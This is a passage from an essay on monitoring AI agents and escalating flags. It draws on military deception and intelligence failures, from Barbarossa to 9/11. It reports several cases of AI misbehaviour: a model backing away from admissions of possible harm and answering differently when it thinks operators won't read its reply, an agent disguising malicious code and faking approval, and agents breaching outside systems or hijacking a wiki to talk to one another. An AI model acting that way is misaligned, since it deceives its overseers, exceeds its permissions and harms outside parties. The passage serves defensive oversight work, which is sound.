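The team should record how often a challenge changes the decision. If 250 challenges in a year change nothing, the dismissals may have been sound, or the challenges may have become a formality. Including a few cases with known answers would help the team tell which.

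### Deciding in advance what would change the reviewer's mind

People can adjust an explanation indefinitely if they never say what it rules out. Mythos 5 did this when questioned. It had estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, but when Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it called the 5% a "lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1% or 2%. In cases where Mythos 5 had admitted some possibility of real harm and was then asked why it was continuing, it backed away from the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

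A reviewer can guard against explaining a flag away by writing down, before closing it, what they would expect to see if the harmless explanation were true and what would lead them to reopen the case. The historical cases show what such notes might have contained.

| Harmless explanation | What it predicts | What should reopen the case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The aircraft are the expected B-17s | About a dozen planes | A much larger contact |
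| Egypt is waiting for long-range aircraft | War plans that depend on those aircraft | Signs of a plan that doesn't need them |
| Hamas is repeating an earlier exercise | The same signs on the same scale | More SIM cards, a wider area or new kinds of signs |
| Mythos 5 is in a simulation | No contact with machines outside the test | An outside machine installing the package |

When reviewers dismiss a flag, they need to write down what would make them reopen it, because such conditions are easy to write in hindsight. A useful entry names a record that someone can search and a date for searching it. "Reopen if anything suspicious happens" is too vague, but software can watch for "Reopen if this agent connects to any address outside the test network before Friday" without taking more of the reviewer's time.

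The entry should also cover the assumption behind the explanation. In 1973, watching for new aircraft was not enough, because Egypt no longer needed them to attack. If a reviewer dismisses a flag because the environment is isolated, the entry should require testing the isolation from inside the environment, as well as looking for harm that would follow if it failed. In Anthropic's incidents, such a test would have found the open connection before a model did.

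When the condition occurs, the software should send the flag to a different reviewer, because the first reviewer has already found one harmless explanation and may well find another.

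## Allowing for deliberate deception and manufactured noise

Reviewers often come up with a harmless explanation themselves, but an opponent can also supply one on purpose. Much of the noise around Pearl Harbor was accurate information about other Japanese operations, and most of it would have existed whether or not anyone in Hawaii was listening. Manufactured noise differs because its maker can adapt it to the observer. After a team improves its filter, a cleanup script keeps deleting files the same way, but an opponent who learns what the filter looks for can change the evidence it receives. More information usually helps against ordinary noise, but it may not help against deception if the opponent controls its source.

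### Adding doubt or removing it

In *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980) define deception as deliberately misrepresenting reality to gain a competitive advantage. Deception succeeds only if it changes what the target believes, the target acts on that belief, and the deceiver benefits from the action.

They distinguish two kinds of deception. Ambiguity-increasing deception gives the target several plausible stories, so that it delays a decision or spreads its forces too thinly. Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies staged threats to Scandinavia, other parts of France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. This helped keep German forces in Norway and the Balkans when Hitler needed them in France. Misleading deception makes one wrong answer look certain. The Allies also simulated an army in southeast England that seemed to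 be preparing to land at Calais, and strong German forces waited at Calais for six weeks after the real landing. The two kinds can overlap, because a target that doubts the wrong answer may still end up confused. A US Army manual quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) makes the same distinction.

Misleading deception is probably harder for a monitoring team to notice than deception that confuses it, because misled reviewers agree and close cases quickly, which looks like good work. When reviewers are confused, they disagree and leave cases open, so the team knows it has a problem.

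Conditioning is a slower method, in which the deceiver repeats something harmless until the observer is used to it and ignores the real event. In February 1942 two German warships, the Scharnhorst and the Gneisenau, sailed through the English Channel, and British coastal radar did not detect them in time. The Germans had gradually strengthened their jamming of the radar over a long period. R.V. Jones, a British scientific intelligence officer, later admitted that the British had become used to the jamming and had not realized that their radar was almost useless.

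Conditioning can also happen without an opponent. If an AI company's permission warnings rise by 3% a week, no single week looks unusual, but the weekly count more than quadruples in a year. A team should therefore compare each week's count with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous week's.

Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, argues from experimental psychology that deception works best when it supports what the target already thinks. He gives an extreme example from the Second World War, in which British intelligence tried to discredit one of the German agents it had secretly turned, hoping to make its other turned agents more credible. The Germans refused to believe that the agent was disloyal, however blatant his behavior became.

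Deception can fail when it contradicts what the target believes. In 1943 the Allies pretended to prepare an invasion of France, but Germany did not reinforce the coast because its intelligence service thought Britain had too few troops to invade. The next year the Allies invented enough extra divisions to make the threat believable.

### Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on June 22, 1941, and caught thousands of Soviet aircraft on the ground. Stine (1974), reviewing *Codeword Barbarossa* by the deception scholar Barton Whaley, notes that Whaley lists 84 separate warnings believed to have reached Soviet intelligence.

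Whaley attributes the surprise to a deliberate German deception campaign. Germany couldn't hide an army on the Soviet border, so it lied about why the army was there. It first leaked word that the troops were on maneuvers to prepare for invading Britain. Hitler may also have written to Stalin. Steury (2006), in a review of *What Stalin Knew* by the former CIA officer David Murphy, describes two letters in which Hitler claimed that he was moving troops east to protect them from British bombing and to conceal the coming invasion of Britain. Hitler also gave his word of honor that he would not attack the Soviet Union. The letters come from published Russian sources, and their authenticity is open to question.

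The most effective false clue was the expectation that Hitler would present Stalin with an ultimatum before any attack. Observers around the world expected one because of how Hitler had behaved before invading Czechoslovakia and Poland. Daniel and colleagues write that the expectation seems to have grown out of international rumor, and that Hitler then reinforced it. If an ultimatum was coming, the troops on the border could be there to add pressure, and Stalin could wait for the demands before mobilizing. In Whaley's words, the ruse made Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong." Because he was certain rather than confused, a better way of separating signals from noise would not have helped him much.

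Steury blames Stalin alone for ignoring his intelligence. Stalin was convinced that Hitler would not attack until he had settled his war with Britain, and he dismissed warnings as disinformation or provocation. To avoid provoking Germany, he even let German planes fly reconnaissance missions deep into Soviet territory. His officials also had reason to fear him. Ivan Proskurov, who headed military intelligence in 1939 and 1940, insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and the regime shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, did well while suppressing or altering reports that contradicted Stalin's views.

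Some of the warnings were weaker than they look now. Steury points out that German troop movements in July 1940 were not necessarily preparations for an invasion, and that Stalin had no particular reason to trust Churchill or Roosevelt when they tried to warn him.

Whaley and Steury emphasize different causes, but their accounts are compatible. Germany supplied an innocent explanation for a buildup that everyone could see. Stalin would hardly have kept accepting it through more than 80 warnings if he had not already believed something similar and if his officials had felt free to argue with him. His own belief probably mattered more than the German campaign, although the campaign helped him keep it.

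### Egypt's exercises before October 1973

Egypt also had to prepare an attack in full view of its enemy. From 1968, it held large maneuvers each spring and autumn, and it used the autumn 1973 exercise, called Tahrir 41, as cover for the attack. The historian Tal Tovy describes the plan in a chapter of *Weaving the Tangled Web*, edited by Rein (2018).

On September 27 Egypt called up about 140,000 reservists, and on October 4 it released many of them, as though the exercise were ending. Egypt lost little by releasing them, because its front-line units consisted of regular soldiers. Several times, convoys carried bridging equipment to the Suez Canal and drove away again, leaving some of it hidden nearby. The army announced over open channels that soldiers could sign up for a pilgrimage to Mecca, knowing that Israel would be listening. On the morning of the attack, Israeli lookouts could still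 see Egyptian soldiers swimming and fishing in the canal. Division commanders learned the date of the attack only on October 3, and brigade and battalion commanders on October 5, which meant that many officers believed they were on an exercise and acted accordingly.

Egypt had also studied how Israeli leaders thought, mainly from their press interviews. It then used reports of poorly maintained equipment and of quarrels with Syria to encourage their belief that it was too weak to fight.

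The earlier exercises were much weaker evidence than they seemed. If an observer knows only that ten exercises in a row ended harmlessly, the chance that the next one will end differently is 1 in 12, or about 8%, according to Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases. That is too high to ignore when the other possible outcome is an invasion.

Even 8% may be too low, because the rule assumes that nobody is arranging the sequence to mislead the observer. An army planning a surprise might hold ten harmless exercises, just as a peaceful army would, so the exercises barely help the observer tell the two apart. The amount of bridging equipment at the canal would have been better evidence than the number of convoys that had come and gone. An AI team can likewise track the permissions an agent has accumulated, as well as checking whether its latest request resembles earlier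 ones.

Israel's mistaken belief predated Egypt's deception. The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming* reports that Israeli intelligence had considered an Egyptian attack unlikely since at least August 1970, while the team that carried out Egypt's deception plan began work only several months before the war. The plan mainly served to explain away the troops at the canal and conceal the date of the attack. Israel got about ten hours' warning instead of the 24 to 48 hours it expected. The alert of May 1973 had also made another call-up harder to justify.

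Ahram Online's *Strategic deception in the October War*, an Egyptian account, gives the deception plan much more credit. Egyptians have a reason to emphasize Egyptian skill, but Israeli officials also look better if a brilliant ruse defeated them. The Israeli institute ICGS goes further and treats Ashraf Marwan, an adviser to Sadat who spied for Israel, as a double agent who helped plant the "Concept." Historians dispute this, and the Concept had probably once been accurate, so nobody needed to plant it. Tovy can't determine whether Egypt's diplomatic talks with the United States in the months before the war were part of the deception. Sadat may have been keeping both diplomacy and war open as options.

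### Hamas's restraint before October 2023

Hamas fought Israel in May 2021 but stayed out when Israel fought Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023. Israel was also letting thousands of Gazans work in Israel, and many Israeli officials concluded that Hamas preferred economic benefits to another war.

At least some of the restraint was deliberate deception. Israeli soldiers later seized minutes of Hamas leadership meetings, which The New York Times described in 2024. The minutes show leaders avoiding smaller clashes so that Israel would think Hamas wanted calm. The wartime intelligence about Hamas's two earlier near-attacks supports this reading.

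Restraint is hard to interpret because a group that fears war and a group saving its strength for a surprise attack would both avoid small fights. Israeli officers needed evidence that would distinguish the two, and the attack plan and the training for it came closer to doing so. Hamas kept the border fairly calm but did not hide its training from the sergeant V. or the soldiers watching the fence. Israel's own belief that Hamas feared war therefore seems to have mattered even more than Israel's beliefs did in 1973, when Egypt had a cover story for most of what Israel could see. The Israeli inquiries may yet change that judgment.

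Any such division of responsibility is partly guesswork. Daniel and colleagues point out that the most common deceptions reinforce an existing belief or add to existing uncertainty, so nobody can know whether the target would have made the same mistake without being deceived. R.F. Hesketh, who helped run the Calais deception, illustrated this with Aesop's fable of the fly that sits on a chariot's axle and takes credit for the dust the chariot raises.

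### What Anthropic found in 2026

In its four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found no attempts to conceal actions or evade oversight, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned tasks. The noise came mostly from ordinary rule-bending and ambiguous settings. None of the four prompts specified which systems the agent was allowed to attack. A monitor judged Claude Mythos 5's actions harmless because of the model's reasoning, but Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

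In one less reassuring experiment, Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at various points and asked the model whether it might be causing real harm. The model acknowledged this 13% of the time, rising to 27% when Anthropic presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic does not consider the effect large, but it suggests that the model's account depends partly on who it expects to read it, which is a good reason not to rely on that account alone.

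The UK AI Security Institute's test adds to the evidence from the four incidents. An agent in the test disguised malicious code and faked an approval for it. So agents can deceive the people checking their work, though a single test can't show how often they do.

### Whether to prepare for deception now

The best argument for preparing is that four incidents without concealment are too few to be reassuring. If 53% of all such incidents involved concealment, the chance of finding none in a random sample of four would still be about 5%. These four were not a random sample either, because incidents without concealment are easier to find. Some defenses also have to be in place beforehand, since a developer can't create an independent log of a run that has already ended.

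However, most of the known failures had simpler causes than deliberate deception, such as an open internet connection, a wrong setting and carelessly dismissed flags. An engineer who spends a month on hypothetical scheming AIs cannot spend that month fixing these problems.

People may also overestimate how common deception is. Heuer suggests that successful deceptions are easier to remember than similar operations that involved no deception. Earlier researchers had estimated that more than 80% of military operations involved deception, but *Military Deception in Focus* found it in only 30% to 53% of operations in a random sample of 40 battles. Neither figure is a base rate for AI agents, because they are not at war with their developers, but the gap shows how far off an estimate based on famous cases can be.

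Too much suspicion also causes mistakes. Daniel and colleagues cite a survey of ten cases in which one side in a conflict obtained an apparent windfall of secret information from the other. Five of the windfalls were genuine and five were plants. The recipients believed all five plants and dismissed four of the genuine ones as too good to be true. An AI team convinced that its agents are scheming could make a similar mistake by treating a clean log as a sign of skillful scheming, and then no evidence could change its mind.

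Monitoring teams should first address the plainer faults and build defenses that help whether an agent is lying, mistaken or careless. In Anthropic's incidents, nobody was hiding the open internet connection, but an alert from independent network logs would still have exposed it. Until there is more evidence of deception, work that helps only against a deliberate deceiver probably deserves a small, fixed share of the monitoring budget.

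### Evidence that the agent cannot shape

A record is most useful against deception if the agent did not write it, can't change it and had no influence over what it includes. Many of the records reviewers use do not meet all three conditions.

| Record | Who or what produces it | What the agent can influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's final report | The agent | All of it |
| A summary of the transcript | Another model, which reads the agent's account | Potentially much of it |
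| A results file in the agent's workspace | A test program | The contents, if the agent has permission to edit the file |
| A connection log | Network equipment that the agent can't log in to | Only which connections it makes |
| A repeat of the tests on a clean machine | Another team | Only the work being tested |

The last two are the most trustworthy, but they don't cover everything. For example, a connection log can show that an agent contacted an outside company, but not whether the agent thought it had permission.

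Anthropic's experiments with edited transcripts don't depend on the model's own account either. But the company is less certain of the experiments' results than of the model's written reasoning and answers, partly because researchers have less experience interpreting such results. The experiments are useful for checking what the model writes, but they don't replace it.

### Independent channels

Several reports that seem independent can come from one source. During the Second World War, Britain controlled the whole German spy network in England, and Germany was flying fewer and fewer reconnaissance missions over the country. The spies could therefore confirm one another's false reports with little to contradict them. In the Mediterranean and North Africa, Germany still had agents whom Britain did not control, and British deception there was less precise and less predictable.

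If a report is four times as likely to appear when a claim is true as when it is false, three independent reports of that quality multiply the odds that the claim is true by 64 (4 × 4 × 4). If the same person wrote all three, they multiply the odds by only about four. An agent's reasoning, its final report and another model's summary of both all depend on the agent's account, so a reviewer should count them as roughly one source and a connection log as a second.

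Deceivers also benefit from knowing whether the target believes them. Britain was decrypting German messages, so it could see how Hitler and his staff were reacting and adjust its stories. AI developers can withhold this kind of feedback by storing monitors' scores, thresholds and reviewers' notes where agents can't read them.

### Random audits

In a random audit, an auditor examines transcripts chosen by chance, whether or not a monitor flagged them. An agent can't predict which transcripts will be chosen, so it can't know which ones to make look harmless. Audits can also reveal kinds of misbehavior that the monitors consistently miss.

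A small random audit will almost never find a rare case, however. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 million transcripts produced each week contain serious misbehavior. An auditor who reads ten randomly chosen transcripts a week has a 1 in 500,000 chance of finding a serious case each week, and would find one about every 9,600 years. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 20, the sample would have to contain about 14 million transcripts a week, which only automated monitors could read.

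To find serious cases, the auditor should choose more often from agents that could do great harm. The numbers in this table are again invented, and in this example the auditor recognizes every serious case.

| Where the ten transcripts come from | Transcripts a week | Serious cases among them | Average time to find one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All agents | 100 million | 20 | 9,600 years |
| Agents able to change safety tests or monitoring settings | 50,000 | 10 | 10 years |
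| Runs that did change a safety test or monitoring setting | 500 | 5 | 10 weeks |

The same ten readings find about 50,000 times as many serious cases on average when the auditor takes them from the smallest group, where such cases are much more common. But that group leaves out 15 of the 20 serious cases. Identifying it also requires a reliable record of which runs changed something, and the agents must not be able to edit that record.

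Access lists can be wrong too. The agents in Anthropic's four incidents officially had no internet access, so an audit weighted by official permissions might have put them in a low-risk group. The weights should therefore reflect what tests show agents can reach in their environment and how much harm they could do there. A team could take six of its ten transcripts from the smallest group, three from other agents with dangerous access and one from everything else. It would find a serious case about every 17 weeks on average, and any part of the company could still be audited.

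At ten audits a week, the auditor can go beyond the transcript, for example by comparing an agent's final report with the connection log and repeating one of its tests on a clean machine. The draw should happen after the runs have finished, on a system the agents can't reach.

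## Passing a warning to someone who can act on it

A reviewer or auditor who finds a real case usually can't fix the vulnerability the agent used or notify the people it harmed. Someone with more authority has to do that, and the warning may pass through several people first. Each of them can delay it, shorten it or assume that acting on it is someone else's job. These losses compound, so a longer chain loses more warnings.

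### Lieutenant Siman-Tov's reports

On October 1, 1973, five days before the Yom Kippur War, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov wrote that Egypt's exercise along the Suez Canal seemed to be camouflage for a real crossing. Siman-Tov tracked Egyptian units for the intelligence department of Israel's Southern Command. He gave the report to his superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, and followed it with another on October 3, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Gedalia believed, like his own superiors, that Egypt was only holding an exercise, and he did not pass on either report.

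Other Israeli intelligence officers also resisted the prevailing "Concept," although another Jewish Virtual Library article calls Siman-Tov the only military intelligence researcher who did. The head of naval intelligence thought Egypt's navy was preparing for war, and Northern Command's intelligence officer thought the same of Syria's army. By October 5, five of the six senior analysts who followed the two countries at headquarters considered war certain or highly likely. Israel's leaders knew nothing of this because they received a single agreed estimate that rated war unlikely.

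The estimate was so one-sided partly because Zeira, the head of military intelligence, wanted it to be clear. He told the Agranat Commission that he served the chief of staff best by giving "the clearest and sharpest estimate possible," and accepted that any mistake would then be clear and sharp too. Chorev (1996) quotes this testimony in *Surprise Attack: The Case of the Yom-Kippur War* and argues instead that intelligence officers must make sure decision makers know about doubts. That seems right, because a chief of staff who heard "unlikely, but five of our six specialists disagree" would at least have known whom to question.

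Siman-Tov's reports probably would not have persuaded Zeira, who had heard similar worries from the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. They might have had more effect on someone else. But the Agranat Commission (1974) found that only one body evaluated intelligence for the chief of staff, the defense minister, the prime minister and the cabinet. A report that stopped inside that body had no other way to reach them.

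A warning about Syria did reach people who could act on it. On September 24 Major General Yitzhak Hoffi, who led Northern Command, told the general staff and Dayan, the defense minister, that Syria was massing tanks and missiles near the Golan Heights at an unprecedented rate. Dayan visited the Golan two days later, and Israel sent more tanks and infantry. The reinforcements were small, but Jewish Virtual Library credits them with preventing a complete defeat there on the first day of the war. As a general, Hoffi could speak to the minister in person, while Siman-Tov was a lieutenant and only his boss read what he wrote.

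In *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War*, Ben-Zvi (1995) uses the Golan episode to argue that historians pay too little attention to what happens after leaders recognize a threat. Dayan recognized a threat but did not call up the reserves. Ben-Zvi thinks the main mistake was an outdated, low opinion of the Arab armies' abilities. If so, passing on every report would not have been enough, because leaders who expected to win easily saw little need to hurry.

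### Warnings that changed or stopped on the way

The most specific warning came from Ashraf Marwan, the Egyptian presidential adviser who spied for Israel. On the night of October 4, Marwan's handler in London sent the Mossad a telegram saying that war was imminent and that Marwan wanted to meet its chief, Zvi Zamir. "We had never had a telegram like that," Zamir's aide, Freddie Eini, later testified, according to Ynetnews' *Declassified documents reveal failures of Yom Kippur War*. But Eini did not pass the warning on in time. He said this was military intelligence's job, according to Lappin's *Declassified Yom Kippur war papers reveal failures*.

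In Jewish Virtual Library's account, Zamir told Zeira about the telegram but did not tell the prime minister, the defense minister or the chief of staff. He then flew to Europe to meet Marwan, and Zeira waited to hear from him. Both intelligence chiefs knew of the warning on Friday, but neither made sure that it reached the people who could mobilize the army.

Zamir called at 3:45 on Saturday morning to say that war would come that day. Somewhere on the way from Marwan to Israel's leaders, "before sunset" became "sunset," which was at 5:20 p.m., and then somehow 6 p.m. Egypt and Syria attacked at 1:55 p.m., so the original wording, though vaguer, would have served Israel better. The Agranat Commission found that the error of about four hours had further disrupted the deployment of the regular forces, particularly at the canal.

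A model that summarizes a flagged transcript can make the same kind of mistake. It can shorten "the agent obtained a password, which may still work" to "the agent obtained a password," which gives the reader no reason to hurry. Developers know little about how often this happens. Anthropic, for one, had not extensively tested its summarizing step.

Secrecy also kept officers from combining evidence, as it had with Japan's decrypted messages in 1941. On September 25, 1973, King Hussein of Jordan secretly met Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, and warned her of an Egyptian and Syrian attack. Brookings reports that a few aides listened from a back room, including the head of military intelligence's Jordan desk. Northern Command's intelligence officer, who was worried about the Syrian buildup, never learned of the meeting.

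In September 1973, an intern at the US National Security Agency concluded that war was imminent, and her colleagues gradually came to agree. But the agency could not issue that judgment because it was not allowed to produce "finished intelligence," according to Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*. The intern briefed the CIA on October 4, which was skeptical.

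### The warnings before September 11, 2001

On September 11, 2001, al-Qaeda hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission traced several warnings that had stalled inside the FBI and the CIA.

On July 10, 2001, Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, sent a memo to headquarters and to the New York office. An unusual number of people of interest to investigators were attending flight schools in Arizona, and Williams suggested that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to such schools. He recommended that the bureau compile a list of flight schools and seek visa information about their students. The addressees included the managers of two headquarters units, but neither saw the memo until after the September 11 attacks, and the New York office took no action.

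The commission thought prompt action on the Phoenix memo might have made the FBI take the next warning more seriously, but did not believe it would have uncovered the plot. Williams had been thinking more about bombs on aircraft than about suicide pilots.

That warning came in August from a flight school in Minnesota. Zacarias Moussaoui, who had little flying experience, wanted to learn to handle a Boeing 747, and staff at the school called the FBI. Immigration officers arrested him on August 16 for staying in the country longer than permitted. Agents in Minneapolis wanted to search his laptop, but headquarters thought they lacked the evidence for a warrant. A Minneapolis supervisor told headquarters that he was trying to keep someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center, and the agent there replied that this was not going to happen.

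The dispute never reached anyone senior enough to settle it. Michael Rolince, who led the FBI's international terrorism section, heard about Moussaoui in two brief hallway conversations, and was told only because the Minneapolis office might call to complain. The acting head of that office spoke to Rolince's subordinates but decided not to appeal to anyone above them. The CIA's director heard about the case before the attacks, but the commission found no evidence that the FBI's acting director did.

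In early 2000 the CIA learned that a suspected al-Qaeda member, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had a US visa, and that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA's inspector general later found that 50 to 60 people had read at least one of six cables about the men's travel, but nobody put the two men on the watchlist at the time. Mihdhar left the United States that June and returned without difficulty in July 2001. He and Hazmi were among the hijackers of the plane that hit the Pentagon.

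An FBI agent working at the CIA drafted a message telling the bureau about Mihdhar's visa, but a CIA officer told him to hold it. Later that day a CIA cable stated that the FBI had received copies of Mihdhar's travel documents, so anyone who read it had reason to think the FBI already had the information. Investigators could not find good evidence that the FBI had received the copies.

If 55 readers had each independently had a 5% chance of acting, the chance that none would act would have been about 6%. More likely, they shared a reason for not acting, such as the belief that someone else was responsible. The commission concluded that nobody was firmly in charge of the case and able to gather information from other agencies and assign tasks.

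The CIA finally asked for the two men to go on the watchlist in late August 2001, when both were already in the United States. The FBI then asked its New York office to look for Mihdhar but marked the request "routine," which gave the office 30 days, and the attacks came two weeks later.

Hindsight makes these warnings look more connected than they were, and a faster search for Mihdhar might still have failed. The procedural faults are easier to establish because we can recognize them without knowing the outcome. For example, a memo on any subject is easy to lose if nobody has to answer it.

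### Three AI incidents

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had found a way to reach an outside chatbot from its restricted environment. Pistillo and colleagues use the case to distinguish three delays.

| Delay | Time in this case | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the agent's action to the monitor's flag | Up to 15 minutes | 9% |
| From the flag to human review | 3 minutes | 2% |
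| From the start of review to stopping the run | 2.5 hours | 89% |

The monitor and the reviewer were quick, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours. An instant flag would have saved at most 15 minutes. Pistillo and colleagues infer from public information that staff are generally expected to dismiss a flag quickly or pause the agent within 30 minutes. If OpenAI had met that standard here, the response would have taken about 48 minutes instead of 2 hours and 48 minutes.

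The timings don't show what caused the last delay. The reviewer may have needed to understand the case, find out who owned the run, or get permission to stop it. More training could help reviewers understand cases, but only a clearer procedure would help them find the owner or get permission.

News of the other two incidents took months to reach the people affected. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026; The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, 2026). The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm, but police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

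In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

### Slow detection and slow disclosure

A delay of two or three months can combine slow detection, where the developer takes a long time to learn what its agent did, with slow disclosure, where the developer knows but doesn't tell the people affected. If OpenAI had found the Medicare breach in June, a better monitor would not have helped the Australian government hear about it sooner. A stricter disclosure rule would have made almost no difference if OpenAI had found the breach the day before telling the government.

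Anthropic took seven months to notice its January 2026 break-in, which was a delay in detection. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes a delay in disclosure. OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a wiki page to communicate with one another, but kept this quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. The company has since begun work on a framework for disclosing such incidents.

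For every serious incident, a developer should therefore record when the agent acted, when a person at the company first understood that something was wrong, when the company contained the problem, and when it told those affected. If the developer publishes only the first and last of these times, outsiders can't tell which failure needs fixing. Legal deadlines can also leave out part of the delay. California's 2025 frontier AI law gave developers 15 days to report certain critical incidents, but the period began when they discovered the incident, so it didn't include the time they took to discover it.

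It can be reasonable to wait before publishing, because a public report can reveal a weakness that others could exploit, and early accounts are often wrong. Anthropic's hurried first report on its break-ins, for example, was partly wrong.

None of this justifies failing to tell the affected organization. A developer could send it a short private notice within a day or two, giving the time, the systems involved and what is still uncertain, and publish a fuller account later. The organization could then search its own logs and change its passwords. Public disclosure can also prevent harm. The 9/11 Commission thought that publicity about Moussaoui's arrest might have derailed the plot.

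### When 5,000 flags arrive at once

Delays get much worse if an incident produces more flags than people can read. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of a company that receives 5,000 flags but reviews about 50 transcripts a week. The backlog would take about 100 weeks to clear, even if reviewers ignored every new flag. Meanwhile, misbehaving agents could keep causing damage and producing more flags.

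The company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge. Reviewing 5,000 flags at ten minutes each takes about 833 hours, so 21 people working full time could finish in a week. A developer could train such a group in advance, but a week is far too long if the agents are still running.

Reviewers can decide whether to stop the agents after reading a sample of the flags. Suppose 200 agents produced the 5,000 flags, apparently for the same reason. Four people could read a random sample of 20 in about 50 minutes. If only 10% of the flags were real, the chance of finding five or more real cases in the sample would be about 4%. Finding five would therefore be good evidence of a widespread problem, and the team could pause all 200 agents and read the remaining flags later.

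If pausing an agent for an hour costs $500, pausing 200 of them costs $100,000. A reviewer is unlikely to spend that much on their own initiative, so managers should decide beforehand who may do so. The team also needs to keep one or two people on the ordinary queue, since an unrelated serious case could arrive that week.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments treat a sudden rise in response times as a sign that human review is failing. Companies could also track response times internally, for example by alerting a senior manager when any severe flag is still unreviewed after its deadline. An average response time would be less useful, because hundreds of quickly dismissed mild flags can hide one severe flag that nobody has opened.

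Companies with backlogs are also tempted to let AI agents handle flags without people. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report flags handled this way separately, with their own response times. Automatic pausing seems reasonable because a person can reverse it. Letting an AI dismiss severe flags is riskier because a person may never review them.

### An escalation procedure

The cases suggest rules for what to do once a reviewer thinks a flag may be real. The deadlines in this table are examples, and a team would have to adjust them to how quickly its AI agents can do damage.

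| Severity | Example | Owner | First human look | Decision to stop or clear | Who else hears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | An agent skipped a permission check in a sandbox | The team running the agent | 1 week | 2 weeks | Nobody, but the case goes in a log |
| Serious | An agent changed shared files without permission | The reviewer on duty | 2 hours | 4 hours | The head of safety |
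| Critical | An agent entered an outside system or tampered with a safety test | A senior duty officer | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | The heads of safety and security, and any outside victim |

The owner of a case should be a named person with a named substitute, not a mailing list. The sender should own the case until the recipient accepts it, and the software should keep reminding both of them until then. Under this rule, Williams would have known that nobody at headquarters had taken on the Phoenix memo, and Eini could not have assumed that military intelligence would pass on Marwan's warning.

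The boundaries between senior jobs need the same attention. The Agranat Commission found no clear division of authority among Israel's prime minister, defense minister and chief of staff. An AI company could have a similar gap if the research team controls an agent's run, the security team controls its network access, and each expects the other to act. One person should have the authority to order both teams to act.

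Reviewers should be able to pause a run without asking the team that owns it. This matters most at night and on weekends, when the run's owner may be asleep. Restarting the run should require someone else's approval, so that a busy project team can't undo the pause. A blocking monitor is not a full substitute for pausing, because it usually stops individual actions and the agent can keep looking for another way to do the same thing.

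The message that goes up the chain should preserve doubt and urgency. For example:

"At 09:20 the agent logged in to a server outside the test network, and it still has a working password. I think there is a 60% chance that it had no permission. The second reader thinks the login was part of the test. Please disable the password by 10:00, and ask the test's owner which servers it covers."

Such a warning takes a few minutes to write and includes the disagreement that Zeira's estimates left out. The deadline depends on what the agent can still do, not on how certain the reviewer is. The recipient should repeat back the main facts and the decision in a sentence, which would catch an error like the one that turned "before sunset" into 6 p.m.

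The message should also link to the exact place in the original transcript. A decision maker won't have time to read a 30-hour run but can read the flagged actions and the instructions in ten minutes, and should always do so in critical cases. *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (Shlaim, 1976) reports that after the 1973 war, the Agranat Commission wanted clear rules for sending raw intelligence to the prime minister and defense minister. It also wanted military intelligence to include its analysts' conflicting views in the estimates it sent out.

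Raw material can also mislead its readers, as in Betts's example of the Cyprus crisis, so reviewers should send the transcript along with their judgment, not instead of it.

### A route around one's superior

A procedure that runs only through managers would not have helped Siman-Tov. When a superior dismisses a case, the reviewer should be able to send it, without permission, to someone outside their line of management, who should have to answer in writing by a deadline. Copying the superior would keep the process transparent, but a reviewer who fears retaliation should be able to leave them out.

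*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends a similar ladder for the findings of outside evaluators. A senior employee responsible for safety would be formally accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Particularly serious ones would go to a government body if the company failed to deal with them. Employees could use the same ladder.

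People may not use a route for passing on a warning even when they have one. The acting head of the Minneapolis office could have called Rolince but chose not to. Chorev recommends protecting cautious junior analysts who raise difficult questions, but a promise of protection may not convince someone whose next promotion depends on the person they are contradicting.

The software should therefore send a case to the outside person automatically, with both sets of reasons, whenever a reviewer marks it as critical and a manager dismisses it. The reviewer then doesn't have to decide whether to bypass the manager. This rule would have sent Siman-Tov's first report past Gedalia on October 1. It would not have helped if the next reader had also believed in the Concept, so the recipient should have different responsibilities, and preferably different information, from the manager.

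Gilboa prefers a less formal remedy. After studying another warning, which arrived 22 hours before the 1973 war and went unheeded, he concludes that the head of intelligence and the chief of staff need to talk constantly. Regular conversation helps because people mention doubts they would not put in a report. This remedy works less well for a junior reviewer who never meets the decision maker, and a brief conversation can convey little, as Rolince's hallway conversations show.

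### The cost of sharing and escalating more

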